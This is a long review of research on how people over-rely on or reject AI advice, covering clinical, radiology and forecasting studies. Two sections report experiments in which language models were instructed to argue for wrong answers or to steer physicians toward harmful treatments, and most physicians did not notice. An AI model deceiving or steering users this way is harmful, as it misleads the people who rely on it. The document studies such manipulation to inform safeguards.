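If the clerk catches 80% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 2% of the right ones, checking saves time only if the tool is wrong more than about 4.5% of the time. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 applications, which takes the clerk 83 hours.

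| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Effect on wrong decisions | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 62 fewer | 82% |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 12 more | 29% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 20 | 19 more | 4% |

With the same checking skill, the clerk improves decisions when using the first tool but makes them worse when using the other two. Once the tool is wrong less than about 2.4% of the time, the clerk's checks add more errors than they remove. They could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add. For example, wrongly cutting off a family's income may be far worse than paying someone slightly too much.

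Rare errors are also hard to catch because people get little practice at spotting them. A clerk who handles 20 applications a day with a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 will wait 50 working days, on average, for its first mistake. Even if the tool is wrong 1% of the time, about 60% of clerks will see no mistake in their first 50 cases. Each case without a mistake gives them another reason to look less closely, so the share of errors they catch will probably fall below 80%.

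The clerk's interests may also differ from the applicant's, because the check takes 5 minutes of the clerk's time, while most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for the clerk and still bad for applicants.

This reasoning does not excuse the students in the flight experiment. Six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, and checking one took only a glance at a gauge that was always right. The attention they saved did not visibly help them with other tasks either, since they were no better with the joystick than the students without the aid.

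### Seeing the evidence and still following the advice

The students may never have looked at the gauges, but in some experiments people cannot avoid seeing the contrary evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as not very sensitive. In fact, the drug was no more effective for one group than for the other. For every patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

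| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients, as judged by physicians (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients, as judged by physicians | 51 | 47 |
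| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians kept to the labels in both experiments. In the second, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" group would recover, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who looked at those totals would see support for the AI, and would find the mistake only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

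That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment patients recovered at the same rate whether or not the physician treated them. Vinas and colleagues point to an *illusion of causality*. If a physician treats many patients and most of them recover, the drug seems to work. The physicians left few "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

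The physicians reasonably believed the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Still believing them after 60 patients was less reasonable. In practice, doctors would also know each patient's history, which might help them spot a bad label.

The order of events may also have mattered. The physicians saw the label before they made any decision, which can lead to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. Similarly, a doctor who first sees an AI's list of possible diagnoses may spend the visit choosing among them and never think of another. Anchoring and discounting can produce the same wrong decision. Vinas and colleagues did not vary the order, but an experiment that gave everyone the same information in different orders could tell the two apart, because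 order should make no difference to someone who weighs the evidence correctly.

People can also search for evidence and still end up more convinced of a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The suspected cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In the clerk's calculation, such a check takes time but catches few errors.

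### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether doctors trained to use language models notice the models' mistakes. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

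| | Unaltered advice | Planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores are averages over all six cases, but only three of them had planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on the cases with bad advice.

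However, every physician had access to GPT-4o, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. A physician who spotted an error and worked the case out alone might still have scored lower than a colleague who saw the right answer. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from losing useful help rather than from automation bias. A third group without the model would have shown whether this was the case. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce such errors.

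Language models may be especially easy to believe because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, called this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### When the adviser argues for the wrong answer

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can defend its answer and respond to objections. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew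 that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The 45.7% figure overstates the model's influence because some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Claude's deceptive arguments still made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone. Quiz takers went along with right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, so they were far from gullible. The model's influence faded over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

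Liu and colleagues analysed the messages and suggest that the model was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. An adviser that argues for its answer also supplies much of the evidence for it, so asking it more questions is not an independent check.

*Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more recent trial in which 225 physicians from 42 countries chose treatments for simulated critically ill neurological patients with the help of an AI assistant. The researchers ran the same model with two sets of instructions, one to follow expert consensus and the other to steer the physicians towards harmful choices. The physicians made the harmful choice 2% of the time with the first version and 49% with the second, while correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

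Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the second version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two suspected that it was steering them. Ordinary medical tools are not instructed to do this, so these figures do not show how often such tools mislead doctors. They do suggest that hospitals should not count on doctors to notice if someone has tampered with a tool.

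### Bias, or the best policy available?

Someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 99% of the time, as in the earlier example, can still accept some of its mistakes, yet many studies count every accepted mistake as bias. Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how much this matters. They gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four that each person received.

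Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was right 75% of the time. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 of them answered it correctly. The other 120 gave the model's wrong answer, which looks like severe over-reliance.

Yet they would have done better by relying on the model more. They also gave about 100 wrong answers to questions that the model had got right. In total, they made around 220 errors, compared with 192 if they had always copied the model. Their difficulty was telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a general warning to trust it less could easily have made their results worse.

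People had some ability to tell whether the model was right. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 cases where they avoided its mistake, they had noticed contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, its replies during the conversation had included arguments for the right answer.

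Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Measuring only over-reliance would have made this approach look successful.

To show that people are biased, an experiment has to rule out that they were using the tool sensibly. The flight experiment does this well because its participants had a reliable source to check, knew that the aid could fail, and did worse on the planted failures than people who had no aid. Comparing people's decisions with those the AI would have made alone also shows whether departing from its advice helped. Eye tracking or a record of clicks can show whether people missed the contrary evidence or saw it and discounted it.

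The error rate in an experiment can also affect how often people follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists could have caught the errors by reading the images carefully, the researchers had given them good reason to trust the system just before it became much less reliable. The results may therefore exaggerate how often radiologists would follow wrong advice from a tool with a steady error rate.

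Another approach is to change only the source of the information. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat written cases of possible urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a diagnostic result. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or the outcome of a dipstick test, a common urine test, with equal accuracy. If physicians change their minds more after the AI prediction than after the dipstick result, a difference in accuracy cannot be the reason.

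## Why do people reject advice that is right?

People often reject an algorithm's correct advice because they have seen the algorithm make mistakes, or because they trust their own judgement more than any adviser's. Psychologists call one form of this "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that is at least as accurate. A person may also have a good reason to override a tool, such as knowing a fact that it lacks, and still be wrong in that case.

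### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. The model used the same information.

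The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

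The researchers repeated the experiment with another person's forecasts as the alternative to the model. They also repeated it twice with a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers.

| | Students, model or self | Students, model or another person | Airlines, model or self | Airlines, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 361 | 354 | 410 | 1,036 |
| Average human error (percentiles or ranks) | 26.6 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
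| Average model error | 22.1 | 22.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Fall in share betting on the model, at most | 41 points | 24 points | 13 points | 16 points |

The last row compares people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model perform. It gives the largest fall consistent with the published significance tests. The true fall is close to that figure unless nearly everyone made the same choice.

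In every version, seeing the model perform made people less willing to bet on it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human forecasts had seen the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could be due to chance.

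People had reason to lose some confidence in the model. Its forecasts for students were off by 22 percentiles on average, which would disappoint anyone who expected near-perfection. But this can't explain why people bet on themselves when they had just watched the model outperform them. Seeing humans make larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in human forecasts, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

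The effect was smaller in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. People may have given its record some weight, but the tasks and participants also differed. The researchers ran the larger airline study because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results.

### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran three further studies in which people again chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, but some could adjust the algorithm's forecasts. Those who could were more willing to use the algorithm, even when they could change each forecast only slightly.

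Adjustments can make good forecasts worse, but limiting their size limits the damage. If people can move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles, the average error can rise by at most 2 percentiles. In the admissions task, the model's error would be at most 24.1 percentiles, still below the participants' 26.6. Allowing small adjustments gets people to use a better forecaster, but it does not teach them when that forecaster is wrong.

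### When people prefer the algorithm

By contrast, people in the judge-advisor experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) moved their answers further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The tasks included forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two results are compatible, partly because only Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors. Their participants who had not seen the algorithm perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster, much like those in Logg and colleagues' experiments.

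People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or another person's. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves, although this comparison is between separate studies. People also give human advisers' opinions less weight than their own, so some apparent aversion to algorithms may be a reluctance to defer to anyone.

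The way researchers measure reliance adds to the contrast. Suppose a forecaster moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards a colleague's. She prefers the algorithm to the colleague, but still gives her own opinion more than half the weight. If an experiment made her bet on either herself or the algorithm, she might well choose herself, which would count as algorithm aversion.

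People also tend to be warier of algorithms when a task seems personal. In earlier research that Logg and colleagues review, people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. People who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor rather than a computer. But preferring a friend's advice is a mistake only if the algorithm predicts the person's taste at least as well.

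In personal decisions, people also care about an adviser's reasons and about keeping control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values did not favour. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting one and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so these refusals may reflect a wish to keep control rather than a dislike of AI.

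People sometimes reject advice from humans more readily than advice from algorithms. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues (2025) in which the monetary risks were the same with either adviser. When there was a risk of betrayal, participants rejected the human experts' advice and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject algorithms' advice in the same way, and any initial aversion to algorithms soon disappeared.

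### Changing only the label

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,280 people. Like the Danish experiment on urinary tract infections, they changed only the stated source of the information. Participants considered medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when its label named an AI, even one working with a physician, and they were less willing to follow it.

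*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT. After allowing for the other factors tested, the source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

Doctors may react less than patients do to a label saying that advice came from AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from. This is evidence against a strong bias among these physicians, although a small trial could miss a modest one. It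 does not show that they relied on the advice appropriately, because they could have accepted wrong recommendations equally often under both labels.

Studies that ask people to guess the source are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists preferred AI-written psychological advice when they did not know who had written it. Yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. They may have preferred it because they thought an expert wrote it, or guessed that an expert wrote it because they liked it. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the label that tells participants who wrote the advice.

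### Has aversion declined?

Aversion may have declined as people have grown used to language models, but the evidence is indirect. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice as worse when it carried an AI label. The October 2026 study found equal ratings, but its doctors had different specialties and tasks from the radiologists. The label also did not change how much the radiologists relied on the advice, so the comparison suggests at most a change in opinion.

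In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of this use was for documentation and summaries, tasks that do not require a doctor to give up a diagnosis because an AI disagrees.

Surveys of people's attitudes to an AI could also miss a change in how much they rely on it. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, and rankings moved further towards the AI's. Yet people did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

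Other research suggests that people still want a human involved. The special-issue introduction describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which clients were more willing to take AI-based financial advice when a human adviser took part, even though the adviser did not improve the advice. The effect was stronger for riskier investments.

Doctors writing in JAMA estimated that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found aversion, according to Medical Economics. That estimate can't show a trend, because it mixes studies from different years and doesn't measure the size of the effect. A convincing test would repeat the same experiment over several years with similar people, assign labels at random, and record people's decisions as well as their opinions.

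### Good reasons to override

Private information can make an override worthwhile, though some judges used it badly. In a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025), also described in the special-issue introduction, a US car-parts chain let employees adjust the forecasts that fed its stock-ordering algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high profit margins, little past sales data or large suppliers.

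People have difficulty knowing when their private information matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people often use *naive advice weighting*, giving an algorithm the same weight in every case. Suppose a manager always averages her forecast with an algorithm's. In an ordinary week, she predicts 200 sales and the algorithm correctly predicts 300, so her average of 250 is 50 too low. The next week the forecasts are the same, but she knows that roadworks will keep customers away. Sales are 200, so her average is 50 too high.

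The manager relies too little on the algorithm in the first week and too much in the second, though her attitude towards it doesn't change. Urging her to trust it more would improve her decisions in the first week but worsen them in the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which facts the algorithm uses helped them judge when their own information justified departing from its advice. Radiologists who give AI predictions too little weight may similarly be combining evidence incorrectly rather than disliking machines.

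A doctor may also have aims that the tool's advice does not serve. In a comparison of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' (Cheng, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Some of the additional tests may have been useful, but a doctor with limited money and appointments cannot order everything that might help.

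*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found this kind of selection among nine primary care physicians. They spread tests over several visits and limited those unlikely to reveal much. They left their initial plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. In the specialist cases, the AI's suggestions raised their adherence to recommended practice from 30.2% to 60.4%. The exact rates are uncertain with so few physicians, but the pattern looks more like selective use of AI than a general aversion to it.

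Doctors who are legally responsible for a decision have reason to reject advice they cannot check or defend. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with AI. Fear of being sued might therefore lead doctors to accept advice they believe is wrong, much as a recommendation protected Kentucky judges from blame.

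Concern for reputation can lead people to reject advice that is right. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* describes a randomised experiment in 2024 that tested how 276 clinicians viewed a colleague who used AI. According to Medical Economics (2025), they rated physicians who appeared to rely on it for a treatment decision as less skilled and less competent. The penalty was smaller when the physician used AI only to check a decision. A doctor might therefore reject advice she believes is right in order to look competent.

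Some people fail to act on advice without having rejected it. Ben-David and colleagues (2025) studied an app that predicted when customers' bank balances would fall below zero and warned them in time to avoid a fee. Many did nothing, although they had no obvious reason to distrust the warning. More customers acted when the messages were simpler, which suggests that the problem was limited attention.

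### Why the override rate is not enough

An override rate combines rejected good advice with rejected bad advice. For yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the AI initially disagree:

$$\text{override rate} = q\,u + (1-q)\,s$$

Here q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, u is the share of right advice that people reject, and s is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Under-reliance is u, and we cannot calculate it from the override rate alone.

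Suppose clinicians at each of two hospitals override the AI in 30 of 100 disagreements. At the first hospital, the AI is wrong in exactly those 30 cases, so every override is right. At the second, the AI is wrong in only five cases, so at least 25 overrides reject right advice. A manager who sees only the 30% rate cannot tell the hospitals apart, and pressing both to override less would make decisions at the first hospital worse.

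In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI in 499 image assessments and rejected its advice in 104 of them. Senior and junior residents rejected it at similar rates (16% and 20% of their disagreements), but the final diagnosis was right in 47% of the senior residents' rejections and only 17% of the junior residents'.

Across all the clinicians, 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a right diagnosis and 71 in a wrong one. Those 71 are not necessarily cases of under-reliance, because there were more than two possible diagnoses and the AI could have been wrong too. Clinicians accepted right advice in 379 cases, so they rejected at most 71 of 450 pieces of right advice (16%), and possibly far fewer.

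## Which users gain from advice, and which are misled?

People with little skill at a task tend to gain the most from correct advice and be harmed the most by wrong advice. Apart from skill, few traits reliably predict who will use a tool well. The most promising is the ability to tell which of one's own answers to doubt. Years of experience, knowledge of AI and general trust in technology each failed to predict this in at least one study.

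### Experience

The mammography experiment with planted errors also tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists assigned each mammogram to one of the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next.

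| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Chose the right category when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Chose the right category when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Expected accuracy with 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions | 62% | 64% | 71% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. The last row applies each group's rates to the mix of suggestions in the main part of the experiment. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, and only the very experienced group did about as well. That group had only five people, however. The experiment also compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without the AI, so some of the fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong could come from harder images.

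*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, avoids that problem because its nine readers checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

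Experience is a much poorer guide to whether a tool helps someone overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment in which AI brought no average gain. The AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and increased another's by 1.3. The researchers tried to predict these differences from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those expected to gain less improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 from one that got worse by 0.36.

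These findings are compatible because the first two studies isolate cases where the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases. An experienced radiologist who resists bad advice may also reject more good advice and so end up with the same average gain as a novice. The AI's accuracy mattered far more than the radiologist's background. When its estimate was within 20 points of the right one, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17.

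### Why novices gain most and lose most

A novice makes more mistakes that the tool can correct, but has less knowledge to recognise the tool's mistakes. Suppose a novice and an expert each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is right in 900 of them, and that the tool is equally accurate on the cases each person would get right alone and the cases they would get wrong.

| | Novice | Expert |
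|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 600 | 800 |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong advice accepted after a right first answer | 50% | 15% |
| Mistakes corrected | 252 | 90 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 12 |
| Right with the tool | 822 | 878 |

Overall, the tool gives the novice 222 more right answers and the expert 78 more. In the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, the novice's right answers fall from 60 to 30 and the expert's from 80 to 68. Novices would get more answers right without the tool only if it were wrong nearly half the time, but an experiment that reported only those 100 cases would make it look dangerous for them. The tool would still do novices more harm than good on a task where the 30 errors it causes are more harmful in total than the 252 it prevents.

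Studies often find larger gains for novices, but not always. In a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2025) at a meal delivery company, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, AI suggestions helped less experienced customer service agents most. *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 study, also found the largest gains among radiologists with little experience, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.3%, could be due to chance. A 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant gain for junior or senior radiologists.

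Luck can also create a false link between low skill and large gains. Suppose a radiologist who normally gets 80% of cases right has a bad run and scores 70% without the AI. Even if the AI were useless, her score with it would probably return to about 80%, and she would look like a weak performer whom the AI had helped. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, and found no significant overall link. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more improvement.

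### Matching the tool to the user

Two equally accurate tools can suit different people. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in video clips of mouse brain vessels. Players judged 150 clips, first alone and then with one of three simulated assistants. The assistants were equally accurate but differed in how often they missed stalls and raised false alarms.

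Novices improved but did not reach the assistant's accuracy. Highly skilled players could usually tell when to follow its advice and kept or improved their scores. Results varied most among players who were about as accurate as the assistant. When these players disagree with the assistant, neither is more likely to be right overall, so the outcome depends on how well they can tell when the assistant is right.

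The players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. An assistant that rarely misses a stall raises more false alarms, in which it marks a flowing vessel as stalled. The players could therefore spot many of its mistakes, and their accuracy improved. An assistant that missed more stalls would have made the mistakes they were worst at catching. A hospital choosing between two settings of the same software would need to know which errors its staff are good at noticing, as well as the software's overall accuracy.

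### Knowing when one is right

Overconfident people under-use good advice because they compare it with an inflated view of their own accuracy. A manager who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 85% will see no reason to defer to a tool that is right 75% of the time. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) tested this in an online hiring experiment with 754 people acting as managers. Telling managers how well they had chosen workers raised the share who delegated the choice to an algorithm from 34% to 50%.

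Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured skill ("ability") separately from self-knowledge ("calibration"). They showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. Some participants also received an AI's estimate. These participants knew the AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best. As Martin (2026) explains in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, ability was a participant's average accuracy, and calibration was how close their average confidence came to that accuracy.

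Less able participants gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated, meaning they judged their own ability more accurately, gained more. People who knew their ability was low gained the most. The published version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, estimates that if everyone were well calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much. Researchers cannot randomly assign calibration, so a related trait may explain part of the difference.

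A person whose confidence is calibrated on average can know that they are right 70% of the time without knowing which 70%. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) applies the term to an AI's confidence, but it describes people equally well.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge 200 yes-or-no cases and get 140 right. They have a tool that is right 75% of the time, on easy and hard cases alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When they disagree with it, they keep their own answer only if they are more than 75% sure.

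| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Stated confidence | 90% in 100 cases, 50% in the rest | 70% in every case | 99% in 100 cases, 80% in the rest |
| Actual accuracy in those cases | 90% and 50% | 70% | 90% and 50% |
| Use of the tool | Follows it in the 100 unsure cases | Always follows it | Never follows it |
| Right with the tool | 165 | 150 | 140 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate and, on average, equally well calibrated. But Ana beats the tool because she can tell which of her own answers to keep, while Ben can only match it because he can't tell which of its mistakes he could correct. Cara can rank her answers as well as Ana can, but she is too overconfident to benefit from this. If feedback led her to lower all her estimates by 20 points, she would follow the tool in the same cases as Ana and also get 165 right. Such feedback wouldn't help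 Ben, who already knows his average accuracy.

The colorectal endoscopists and the most skilled tenth of bail judges had some of Ana's ability, but the knee radiologists had very little.

Helping people match their confidence in their own answers to their accuracy may improve the decisions they make with AI. In an experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants given this help more often sided with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's, which were right 75% of the time. Participants without this help did not beat the AI. However, the help improved only some aspects of their reliance on the AI, and choosing the more confident answer can fail when the person and the AI make related mistakes.

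### Knowledge of AI

A little familiarity with AI may make people more willing to follow it than none or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right.

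One study scored each person's background in AI by combining their answers to two factual questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. After advice from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. This rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the highest scores.

The researchers interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. But the curve includes both good and bad changes of answer, so the fall at the end could mean that people made fewer mistakes or that they rejected more good advice. A separate analysis gives some support to the explanation that they made fewer mistakes. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, about half of the changes made after AI advice were improvements for those with the least background, compared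 with nearly 70% for those with the most. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than humans. On the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for other differences.

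Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures are probably a poor measure of under-reliance. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is almost exactly the number expected if every easy round with an AI adviser was counted, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

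Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the cadets' advantage. Within the two groups, people's AI background, attitudes to AI, age, sex and practice scores did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The cadets' military training may have helped, but they differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

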